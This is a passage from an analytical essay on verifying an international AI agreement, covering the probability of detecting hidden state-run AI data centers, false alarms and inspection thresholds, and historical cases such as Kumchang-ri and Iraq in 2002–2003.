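The original paper multiplied the current hazard rate by the time elapsed, which works only if the number of people who know the secret stays constant. About five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes 2016) replaced this product with the integral of the hazard rate over time. The paper's conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number, but the correction matters for a construction project, where the number can fall once the site is built. Suppose that 2,000 people know about a site in its first year and 100 in each of the next nine, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it. The uncorrected formula gives a 17% chance of exposure by the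 end of the first year but only 9.5% by the end of the tenth, which is impossible because a leaked secret cannot become secret again. The corrected formula gives 24% after ten years.

The hardest part is choosing p. Grimes estimated it from known scandals, and the value most favorable to the conspirators was about 4 in a million per year. The other two rows below are illustrations.

| Chance per person per year (p) | 100 people | 1,000 people | 10,000 people |
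|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |

The longest staff list that Baker and colleagues collected has over 1,000 names, including minor contributors. For a project of that size, the chance of a leak in any given year could be anywhere from negligible to better than even. The model shows how exposure changes with staff size, but it can't provide a reliable probability without better evidence about p.

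The estimate of p likely has errors in both directions. It is too high because the data omit scandals that never came out, and it may also be too high for a loyal, closely watched staff. But it may be too low for detection by a treaty partner, because Grimes studied public exposure, and a treaty partner needs only one source who talks to its intelligence service.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how much this distinction matters. The American public learned of the project only in August 1945, after the first bomb fell on Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union already knew its general outlines and many technical details from people inside it, according to the National Academies. An analyst could therefore count the secret as kept, because the public didn't know, or as lost, because the Soviet Union did. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according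 to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. With p at 4 in a million, that many people would have about a 40% chance of exposing a secret each year. But most of the workers had no idea what they were building, so 129,000 is far too high a value for N.

### Encouraging people to talk

Whistleblower programs are meant to raise p, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year. In a project with 300 people, an increase in p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would raise the yearly chance of exposure from 3% to 26%.

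Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the verifier, so they can recognize false claims. Employees could also meet verifiers regularly in person, which would make it harder to suppress complaints. Scher proposes financial rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone informing on their own government might value an offer of asylum for themselves and their family more than money.

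Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret project whose work was carefully divided would need many people, and that some of them would probably want to speak up, because states would sign a strict agreement only if concern about AI was widespread. This is reasonable to expect of AI researchers in general, but it is less convincing for the staff of a secret site, whom the state would presumably choose partly because they did not share this concern. The state could also keep them away from verifiers, and the regular meetings that make these programs effective require its cooperation.

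For a tip to expose a covert project, someone also has to investigate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and it lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever requested such an inspection.

### Detection before and after a site is running

Underwater data centers are an extreme case of a project that is easy to notice during construction and hard to detect afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea.

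The underwater site would need an estimated 75 to 100 sealed pods and a power cable carrying 150 to 200 MW. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables. Commercial ships carry transponders, and radar satellites can help find ships that switch theirs off. Building the pods takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Analysts already monitor shipyards from space.

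Once the pods were in place, satellites could not see them directly, and the warmth reaching the surface would usually be too slight to stand out. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers of the pods to pick them up, which would generally put the microphones inside the state's territorial waters. Even at that range, the hum of the electrical equipment would resemble that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

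Maintenance could reveal the site later. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some repairs have to be done in person, so Teague and colleagues expect ships to return to the site repeatedly unless its owner buys a lot of spare equipment.

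They conclude that searchers are much more likely to detect such a site during construction or maintenance than in normal operation, but they do not estimate the probabilities. They also consider such a site an unlikely choice. An underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier to build secretly and to maintain, though perhaps easier to detect once it was running. The sharp drop in the hazard rate after construction may therefore be less typical of the sites a state would choose.

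The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about finding a project that has already begun. In discussions of *AI 2040*, the group said it would be very confident by 2040 that no covert project remained, thanks to better lie detectors and methods of checking AI systems without revealing their secrets. It was less sure without that technology, but still thought searchers would very likely detect a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

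Even a 21% chance of detection each year would let searchers catch 90% of projects within a decade. The confidence about 2040 is harder to justify, because it depends partly on lie detectors that do not yet exist. Scher notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening, although weak signals could still prompt an investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

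### Old findings lose their value

The calculations so far assume that a project either existed from the start or would never exist. But a state with no hidden facility this year could start one next year, and this year's search would provide no evidence about it.

Let s be the chance that a state without a hidden project starts one in a given year, and d the chance that a yearly search detects an existing project. If x is the probability of a project just before a search, a clean result lowers it to x(1 − d)/(1 − xd). The possibility of a new project then raises it again. The two changes cancel when

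x = s/d

With s = 2% and d = 30%, x settles at 6.7%. The table starts from a prior of 20% and compares this case with one where no new projects can begin.

| Clean yearly searches | Posterior if no new projects can start | Posterior with a 2% yearly start rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 4.8% |

The probability eventually moves back and forth between 4.8% just after each search and 6.7% just before the next. Fifty years of clean searches are hardly more reassuring than 15. The prior also stops mattering. Even if inspectors knew that a state had no hidden project today, the probability would still climb toward 6.7% over years of clean searches.

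If the searches stopped, the probability would rise from 4.8% to about 14% in five years. An official who cites an old inspection therefore has to account for any covert project the state could have started since.

Better searches reduce the long-run figure only up to a point. Doubling d to 60% would halve the figure to 3.3%, but even a perfect yearly search would leave a 2% chance that a project had begun by the next search. To go lower, governments would have to reduce the start rate, for example through deterrence or by tracking new chips so closely that a new project could not get any.

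The long-run figure is higher if projects become harder to detect with age. Suppose the yearly chance of detection is 30% in a project's first year, 20% in its second and 10% in every later year. With the same 2% start rate, the probability before each search settles at about 15%. Around four-fifths of that comes from projects already past their second year, which searchers would be unlikely to find if they concentrated on new construction.

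### Detection in time

A search that eventually finds a project may still fail if the project has already achieved its purpose. Nuclear inspectors have explicit deadlines for this reason. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, it allows a year.

The equivalent deadline for AI depends on the project's goal. The table uses the earlier hazard rates, with two years of preparation followed by a 10% chance of detection in each year of operation. These rates are invented, and the table applies them to every project, although a larger site would probably be easier to find. The table also assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed.

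| What the project needs to do | Running time | Chance of detection before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Train with 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 56 hours | 44% |
| Train with 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 8 months | 48% |
| Train with 10^27 FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 6.3 years | 71% |
| Run for a decade | 10 years | 80% |

For the shortest project, nearly all useful detection has to happen before anyone switches on the chips, because an annual search of operating sites would almost always come too late. Even a modest yearly chance of detection adds up over the life of the longest project.

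Estimates of how long a hidden project would need are therefore as important as estimates of d. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a state using a hidden 1.5% of its compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) and gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, searchers would have many chances to find the project first.

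The figure depends on how advanced AI is when the deal begins. In the comments on *additional research for plan a*, one of the scenario's authors writes that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion. A hidden project would then start with better AI systems and have less left to do. It would also need less time if algorithms improved faster than expected.

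Governments also need time to respond. If confirming a suspicion and agreeing on what to do takes a year, a project that will matter in five years must be found within four. At the earlier hazard rates, that lowers the chance of detection in time from 59% to 55%, or from 44% to 30% for a project that will matter in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify a response. Exposure of Iran's Fordow plant did not prevent uranium enrichment there, which began more than two years later.

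## Handling false alarms

Most buildings that look suspicious are not hidden data centers, but searchers have to investigate them to find out. If they can make only a limited number of visits, a method that raises many false alarms will find fewer hidden data centers.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of hidden data centers that a method flags, and specificity is the share of innocent buildings that it does not flag. Searchers can estimate sensitivity from trials on test sites. To estimate specificity, they need trials on innocent buildings, preferably ones that resemble data centers.

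Suppose a program scores every building on how much it looks like a data center, and analysts flag every building above a threshold. If they lower the threshold, they flag more hidden data centers but also more innocent buildings, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate, 1 − specificity, at every threshold. Random guessing would give a straight line from the point where analysts flag nothing to the point where they flag everything, while a good program gives a curve that rises steeply at first. Changing the threshold only moves the analysts along the curve, so to get a better curve they need better images or another source of evidence.

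When false alarms are possible, the likelihood ratio for a building that the method does not flag is

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Suppose a building has a 20% chance of being a hidden data center, and a sensor with 80% sensitivity does not flag it. If specificity is 100%, the probability falls to 4.8%, as in the earlier formula. If specificity is 70%, it falls to 6.7%. If specificity is only 20%, it stays at 20%, because the sensor flags 80% of buildings whether or not they are data centers.

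With 99% specificity, a survey of 10,000 innocent buildings is practically certain to raise some false alarms, so a negative finding for the country means that investigators checked the alarms and cleared them. If they never mistake an innocent building for a data center, the whole process has a specificity of 100%, and the likelihood ratio is again 1 − d. But d is now the chance that the survey flags a real facility and investigators then recognize it.

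### Two data centers among 10,000 buildings

Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could house a data center, and two of them are hidden data centers. A survey with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag, on average, 1.8 of the hidden data centers and about 100 of the other 9,998 buildings. A flagged building then has a 1.8% chance of being a hidden data center, which is about 90 times the chance before the survey. But the survey still produces more than 50 false alarms for every hidden data center it flags.

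An agreement may also limit the number of inspections, which was the subject of the 1963 dispute over nuclear tests. If inspectors can visit only 20 of the 102 flagged sites each year and choose them at random, their chance of catching a given hidden facility that year is 0.9 × 20/102, or about 18%.

If the prior probability of a single hidden facility is 20%, a year of 20 clean inspections lowers it only to about 17%. Using the sensor's 90% as the detection probability would wrongly lower it to 2.4%.

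The table compares this survey with two others on the same invented ROC curve.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | True alarms | Chance of catching a given facility with 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 10 | 1.2 | 60% |
| Middle | 90% | 99% | 100 | 1.8 | 18% |
| Low | 98% | 90% | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2% |

The most sensitive survey does worst in the first year because inspectors can visit so few of the sites it flags. The high threshold does best at first, but its chance of finding the facility can never exceed 60%. The middle threshold overtakes it in the fourth year, reaching 71%, if inspectors never repeat a visit. Ranking the buildings by score and working down the list is better than using either threshold.

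A second method can shorten the list. Suppose electricity records identify 90% of the data centers on the list and rule out 95% of the other buildings. About seven sites would remain, inspectors could visit them all, and the chance of catching a given data center would rise to 81%. However, both methods now have to flag a data center for inspectors to find it. One that generates its own power might drop off the list, so it is safer to use the electricity records to decide which sites to visit first than to remove any sites.

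### Buildings that resemble data centers

The specificity of 99% is invented, and a real survey might do worse because so many buildings resemble AI data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss several kinds:

| Type of building | Number | Resemblance to a hidden AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Other data centers above 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 worldwide | Similar buildings, cooling and power use |
| Other data centers above 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 worldwide | The same, on a smaller scale |
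| Cryptocurrency mines | 137 identified in the United States | Computers that run day and night |
| Cold stores | No count given | Steady power use for refrigeration |
| Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants | No count given | Steady power use, often on a large scale |

Ordinary data centers are probably the hardest false alarms to rule out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish them from AI data centers, so someone may have to inspect the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the worldwide count of sites above 10 MW is probably too low because it misses some company-owned data centers and Chinese facilities. Inspectors in China could therefore face more false alarms than that count suggests.

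The 137 American cryptocurrency mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. An average mine could power about 75,000 H100-equivalents, so the steady power use of a 10,000-chip site would not stand out among them. A site of around 1 MW is more likely to be confused with a cold store. About 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers like those at such a site, which is still a large number of buildings.

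Even a search for distinctive objects that nobody is hiding produces false alarms. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which mapped the world's solar farms and wind turbines from satellite images, used a separate model to filter out false positives and notes that such filtering takes considerable labor.

A state hiding a data center would want it to resemble a building that causes false alarms, such as a cold store. Analysts who conclude from an image that a flagged building is a cold store may be right, but they would probably conclude the same about a well-disguised data center.

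### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. International inspectors monitored the freeze. American intelligence agencies began looking for secret nuclear work elsewhere and became suspicious of a large underground site at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the site had dams and a pipeline that might have cooled a reactor, and the military crew that built Yongbyon was working there.

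The agencies disagreed about what this meant. Niksch (2001), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, quotes a late 1997 report in which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concluded that the site "possibly could be a nuclear weapons-related facility by 2003." But in briefings over the following months, the DIA indicated to congressional staff that North Korea was building a nuclear installation. CNN (2013) reports that the CIA and others were more skeptical, and that one senior official could easily think of innocent explanations for nearly all the evidence.

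The suspicion became public in August 1998 and nearly ended American funding for the fuel oil. Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* reports that Congress eventually provided $35 million, but only if the president could certify that North Korea was not conducting nuclear activities outside the 1994 deal. Carnegie Endowment (1998) pointed out that abandoning the deal might have left the site's purpose unknown.

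North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million to let inspectors in. After four rounds of talks, it agreed in March 1999 to allow visits. The United States insisted that it was not paying for access, but it also provided food aid, which different accounts put at 400,000 to 600,000 tons.

Fourteen Americans visited that May, nine months after the suspicion became public. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), they spent two days measuring and filming the tunnels, which were mostly bare rock, and saw no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. Niksch mentions earlier reports that North Korea had removed equipment from the site.

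The empty tunnels were weak evidence, because the DIA had not expected a nuclear facility there until 2003. The State Department's spokesman acknowledged that it was too early in construction for nuclear equipment to be present. The size and layout of the tunnels were stronger evidence. FAS's *Kumchangni* summarizes the official conclusion that the site was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, although substantial changes could make it usable. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000, and its purpose remains unclear.

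The inspections cleared only one site. Niksch cites press reports that American agencies were watching at least ten other suspicious sites in North Korea. Clearing Kumchang-ri removed one reason to suspect a violation, so the probability of a violation should have returned to roughly its level before anyone noticed the tunnels.

### Confidence after a false alarm

CNN reports that the episode left many officials cautious, and some skeptical, about later intelligence on North Korea. Gary Samore, a White House official who had urged the administration to take the site seriously, called this the biggest mistake of his civil service career. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher 2019), a history by a retired CIA analyst, suggests that the DIA saw a nuclear site partly because it was already convinced that North Korea would cheat. An analyst who reads images this way counts the prior twice,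 first when interpreting the images and again when estimating how likely a violation is.

In 2002, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and a North Korean official ambiguously confirmed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that even close American allies doubted this intelligence. It attributed their doubts to American errors over Iraq, so Kumchang-ri may not have been an important cause.

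A false alarm can weaken the response to a later true alarm by reducing confidence in warnings. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden facility exists, and considers a warning ten times as likely if one exists as if none does. A warning would raise its estimate to 71%. If an earlier false alarm had led the government to lower that ratio to three, the same warning would raise the estimate only to 43%.

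### How a record becomes clean

Investigators can flag 100 buildings and still report that they found no undeclared facility. How much that report should lower the probability that one exists depends on how they cleared those buildings.

In the earlier example, an analyst who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 98% of the time but would never find a hidden facility. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of an investigation's quality. A better measure is how often investigators would recognize a real facility among the alarms, which exercises with test sites could help estimate.

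The table assumes a prior of 20% for a single facility, a survey with 90% sensitivity, and 100 alarms. It also assumes that inspections always identify a real facility and that reviews of existing records identify one 70% of the time.

| What happened to the 100 alarms | Detection probability | Posterior if nothing turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visited 20 and left 80 open | 18% | 17% |
| Inspectors visited 20 and officials dismissed 80 without investigating | 18% | 17% |
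| Inspectors visited 20 and analysts reviewed records on 80 | 68% | 7.3% |
| Inspectors visited all 100 | 90% | 2.4% |

The first two searches provide the same evidence, but the second would look much cleaner in an official summary. A useful report would state the number of alarms that inspectors cleared by visiting, the number that analysts dismissed without a visit and why, and the number that remain open.

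Analysts should count an open alarm as a place where a facility could still be. In the first row, the 80 open alarms account for about 15 of the remaining 17 percentage points of probability, though each has less than a 0.2% chance of being the facility. The other two points belong to the roughly 9,900 buildings that the survey never flagged. If suspicion varies among the alarms, analysts should give the more suspicious ones larger shares of the probability.

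### Responding to ambiguous findings

Baker and colleagues propose five increasingly forceful responses when evidence of a violation is inconclusive:

1. **Ask for clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides could settle some questions quietly.
2. **Investigate more closely.** Verifiers could devote more inspections, interviews and satellite time to the suspicious site or organization. The cost to the inspected state would also encourage it to avoid causing ambiguity.
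3. **Use more intrusive methods.** Tests could reveal more than a yes or no answer, and more people could examine confidential records.
4. **Demand a pause.** In an emergency, the state might have to switch off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** Verifiers could reduce the penalty or apply it with some probability, so that a state could not get away with a series of ambiguous violations.

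The first two suit a hidden facility well, though speed matters. The nine months between the news reports about Kumchang-ri and the first visit would have given North Korea time to remove equipment. A pause is less useful because a hidden data center could keep running. Baker and colleagues note that a pause would assure the verifier only that declared data centers were not being used for a violation.

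Partial penalties are harder to justify because honest states would also face them. Suppose a state loses four times as much from a full penalty as it gains by cheating. A quarter of the penalty would then cancel the gain from a violation that always left ambiguous evidence. But an honest state would lose the same amount with every unresolved false alarm, and might leave the agreement.

Making accusers compensate states for false alarms would discourage careless accusations, but it could also reward a state for making innocent sites look suspicious. Nuclear Engineering International reported that North Korea wanted payment if the Kumchang-ri visit showed no wrongdoing. Payments to whistleblowers can create a similar problem by encouraging false allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

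### Where to set the threshold

The main argument for a low alarm threshold is that missing a hidden facility could be far worse than inspecting an innocent building. An inspection is worthwhile if the chance of finding a facility times the benefit of finding it exceeds the cost of the visit. If the chance is 1.8%, the benefit only has to be more than about 56 times the cost. Routine visits to flagged sites might also cause less offense than rare ones, because a visit would no longer imply an accusation.

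The case for a high threshold is strongest when inspections are scarce. A state could also use up inspections by deliberately creating false alarms. In the example with 20 inspections a year, another 100 false alarms would cut the chance of catching a given facility from 18% to 9%. Frequent false alarms can also make an agreement less acceptable to the states bound by it, which is one reason Baker and colleagues considered them when assessing verification methods.

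The best threshold depends on the response to an alarm. A 1.8% chance of a violation easily justifies checking company records and may justify a visit, but it does not justify a public accusation. If a false accusation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability of a violation should be above 50% before anyone makes an accusation.

At Kumchang-ri, the DIA had good reason to investigate a large, unexplained tunnel complex. The trouble began when a tentative suspicion became a public accusation. A former official told CNN that the DIA dropped more of its caveats as its findings went to more senior people. Private talks might have gotten inspectors into the same empty tunnels with less diplomatic damage, although it would have been hard to keep the suspicion from Congress, which was paying for North Korea's oil.

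## A worked assessment of an imaginary country

Veterinary authorities often have to judge whether a country is free of a disease that surveys have not found there, and their calculations use the same kinds of inputs as an assessment of a failed search for hidden data centers. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, which concerns scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, confidence that a disease is absent depends on the number of animals sampled, the accuracy of the test and the "design prevalence", which is the level of infection above which the survey should find cases. For data centers, the equivalent of design prevalence is the size of facility that matters.

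The country assessed below is imaginary, and all its figures are illustrative. Inspectors searched the whole country using satellite images, social media posts and documents from companies that supply data centers. They then visited every suspicious building, since Baker and colleagues expect images and open sources to be most useful when combined with such visits. The inspectors found no undeclared facility.

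The calculation can leave out false alarms because the inspectors followed up every alarm. *Combining information from surveys of several species* also left them out when it estimated the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a tapeworm, because it counted the follow-up tests on possible false positives as part of each survey.

### One search and three sizes

The analyst's prior is 15% that the country has a hidden facility, divided among three facility sizes. The miss probabilities are for the whole search, including the visits. They are invented, but they follow the pattern Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

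| Largest hidden facility (illustration) | Prior | Miss probability | Prior × miss probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | – | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 8% | 90% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The fourth column adds up to 94.4%, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior.

The failed search lowers the probability of a hidden facility of any size only from 15% to 10%, but it lowers the probability of one with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more from 7% to 2.3%. The search had a 69% chance of finding a facility in the two larger sizes. Its chance over all three sizes was only 37%, because more than half of the prior probability was on small facilities, which it would nearly always miss.

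### Adding a blind spot

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a hidden facility, whatever its size, is somewhere that every part of this search would miss, such as deep underground. The earlier miss probabilities then apply only to the other 90% of cases. For a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the miss probability becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 46%. For the other two sizes, it becomes 91% and 19%.

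The probability of a facility with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents rises from 2.3% to 2.8%, and the probability of any hidden facility rises to 10.5%. The blind spot matters most for the largest facilities because it raises the chance of missing one from 10% to nearly 20%. It hardly changes the chance of missing a small facility, which was already 90%.

### The same evidence for a sceptic

A sceptic accepts everything about the search, including the blind spot, but starts with priors three times as high.

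| Largest hidden facility (illustration) | Miss probability | Analyst | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% → 89.5% | 55% → 64.8% |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 91% | 8% → 7.7% | 24% → 25.7% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 5% → 2.4% | 15% → 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 19% | 2% → 0.4% | 6% → 1.3% |
| *10,000 or more* | | *7% → 2.8%* | *21% → 9.5%* |

The sceptic ends at 9.5%, higher than the analyst's starting figure of 7%. The sceptic also becomes slightly more confident that there is a small facility, because the search did more to rule out large ones.

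To justify a prior of 45% instead of 15%, the sceptic would need evidence about 4.6 times as likely if a hidden facility exists as if none does. If the country resembled China, the sceptic might cite chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, enough for 14 sites of 10,000 chips each.

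However, the same research suggests that smuggling is better evidence for small facilities than for large ones. Server listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable. One such seller could supply a site of 1,000 chips, but a site of 10,000 would need the stock of eight or nine sellers, and one of 100,000 more than 80. A sceptic who relied on this evidence might triple the prior only for the smallest size. That would put the probability of any hidden facility at 26%, but the probability of one with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents at 2.9%, almost the same as the analyst's figure.

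### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the next table changes one input to the analyst's assessment with the blind spot. The rows are in order of how much they change the probability that a facility with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents exists.

| Input (illustration) | Range tried | Posterior, 10,000 or more | Posterior, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three priors | One-third to three times the analyst's | 0.9% to 9.5% | 3.4% to 35% |
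| Miss probability at 10,000, outside the blind spot | 20% to 80% | 1.9% to 4.6% | 9.6% to 12.2% |
| Division of the 7% prior between the two larger sizes | All at 100,000 to all at 10,000 | 1.4% to 3.4% | 9.2% to 11.0% |
| Blind spot | 0% to 30% | 2.3% to 3.8% | 10.0% to 11.5% |
| Miss probability at 100,000, outside the blind spot | 5% to 30% | 2.7% to 3.2% | 10.4% to 10.8% |
| Miss probability at 1,000, outside the blind spot | 50% to 100% | 2.8% to 2.9% | 7.7% to 11.2% |

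The priors matter most for both claims, but the ranking of the other inputs differs. The chance of missing a small facility ranks last for the claim about 10,000 or more and second for the claim about any size. An agency that wanted to rule out small facilities would therefore need to spend its research money differently.

The ranking also depends on the ranges, which are judgments. The range of 20% to 80% is wide because a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is at the edge of what the satellite classifier has detected in tests. The blind spot could also warrant a wider range. If that range went up to 60%, the upper figure would be 5.2%, and the blind spot would move to second place.

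Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty, because several could be wrong at once. Combining the sceptic's priors with an 80% chance of missing a 10,000-chip facility and a 30% blind spot gives a 16% probability that a facility with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents exists. Using the lowest values of the same inputs gives 0.4%.

The input that most affects the result may not be the best one to study. Testing would not tell the analyst and the sceptic what the country's leaders want, but an exercise with concealed test sites could narrow the range for the miss probability fairly quickly.

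### Searching again or trying something new

The inspectors could repeat the whole search or use a method that also works in the blind spot. One such method is to use informants, since someone who works in an underground data center can report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year. It is more cautious about sensors that detect underground construction, which may not distinguish a data center from any other tunnel.

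Suppose the new method has a 50% chance of finding a hidden facility of any size, inside or outside the blind spot. That is probably too high for small sites, which have fewer staff who could reveal them. The table gives the probability that a facility with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents exists if nothing turns up.

| Work completed (illustration) | Analyst | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 2.8% | 9.5% |
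| Two searches | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Three searches | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Endless searches | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| One search and the new method | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Two searches and the new method | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The second search is about as useful as the new method. After the first search, roughly three-quarters of the remaining probability of a large facility is outside the blind spot, where another search could find it. The second search has a 46% chance of finding a large facility that the first one missed, compared with 50% for the new method. A third search has only a 31% chance, so the new method is clearly better at that point. Two searches and the new method leave about the same probability of a large facility as an endless series of searches would.

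A larger blind spot makes the new method worthwhile sooner. If the blind spot is 30%, the analyst's probability after the first search is 3.8%. A second search lowers this to 2.8%, while the new method lowers it to 2.0%. The new method is also much better for testing whether a hidden facility of any size exists. With the original 10% blind spot, it reduces that probability from 10.5% to 5.5%, while a second search reduces it only to 8.7%.

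These figures may overstate the value of repeating the search. They are based on the assumption that misses outside the blind spot happen by chance, so that a second search has the same 60% chance as the first of finding a 10,000-chip facility there. If inspectors missed the facility because it has no cooling towers, they will probably miss it again.

The sceptic's probability stays above the analyst's original 2.8% after any of the work in the table, and would remain above it even if the old search were repeated forever. Three searches combined with the new method would lower the sceptic's probability to 2.3%.

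### A checklist for someone else's assessment

A reader who receives a figure such as "2.8%" can ask five questions about it.

1. **Which claim does it refer to?** The assessment should state the smallest facility it covers and the territory. The first calculation for the imaginary country supports both "10%" and "2.3%", depending on the size. In the agreement that Daley imagines, the parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach, which would make it harder to change the size after seeing the results. Territory matters as well. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, which looked for a viral disease of sheep and goats in Georgia and Armenia, left unsampled areas out of its calculations and limited its results to the areas sampled. An assessment of data centers should likewise list the regions and types of building that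 nobody searched.

2. **Which prior did the analyst use?** The reader needs the prior for each size and the evidence behind it. If the assessment also gives the miss probabilities separately, readers with other priors can work out their own answers, as the sceptic did. A report that gives only the final 2.8% does not let them do this.

3. **Which test produced the detection probability?** It matters what sizes the test sites were, whether anyone had tried to hide them, and how many there were. For example, a 40% miss probability might come from a test in which searchers missed 8 of 20 sites. With 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 19% to 64%. If they had missed 80 of 200, the range would be about 33% to 47%. If there was no test, the detection probability is an opinion, and the reader should ask whose.

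4. **How did the analyst treat dependence between methods?** The 40% might also come from multiplying the miss probabilities of two methods that each miss 63% of facilities. If both methods miss the same facilities, the combined figure is still 63%, and the analyst's posterior for 10,000 or more rises from 2.8% to 3.9%. The assessment should name the ways of hiding that would defeat several methods at once, and say how much probability it gives them.

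5. **Which date does it apply to?** The method of calculation that *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls the current standard for animal diseases can carry a result into the next period by adding the chance that the infection has entered since. If the imaginary country has a 1% chance of starting a facility with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents in the year after the search, the 2.8% becomes 3.8% by the end of that year. Old tests of the search method become less reliable too, because more efficient chips make a facility of a given capacity harder to find.

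## Iraq, 2002–2003: clean inspections that were not believed

The analyst and the sceptic in the imaginary country differed only in their priors. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, governments disagreed both about their priors and about how much a search could miss. United Nations inspectors spent almost four months looking for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and found no active program. The American and British governments wrongly remained convinced that Iraq had one.

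### What American intelligence claimed

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint assessment called a National Intelligence Estimate. Its key judgments, released as *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2002), were that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, probably including 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. Most agencies also thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

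The agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many important points. They attributed these gaps to Iraqi "denial and deception" and had high confidence that they were not detecting parts of the programs.

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program, finding no compelling case that Iraq had restarted it. The Department of Energy thought Iraq had restarted it but doubted the main evidence, high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while the Energy Department's experts thought they were for rockets.

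### What the inspectors did

Inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, after an absence of four years. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear work. A UN commission called UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. They worked until March 17, two days before the war began. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives the totals:

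| Inspectors | Inspections | Sites | Sites not inspected before |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNMOVIC | 731 | 411 | 88 |
| IAEA | 237 | 148 | 27 |

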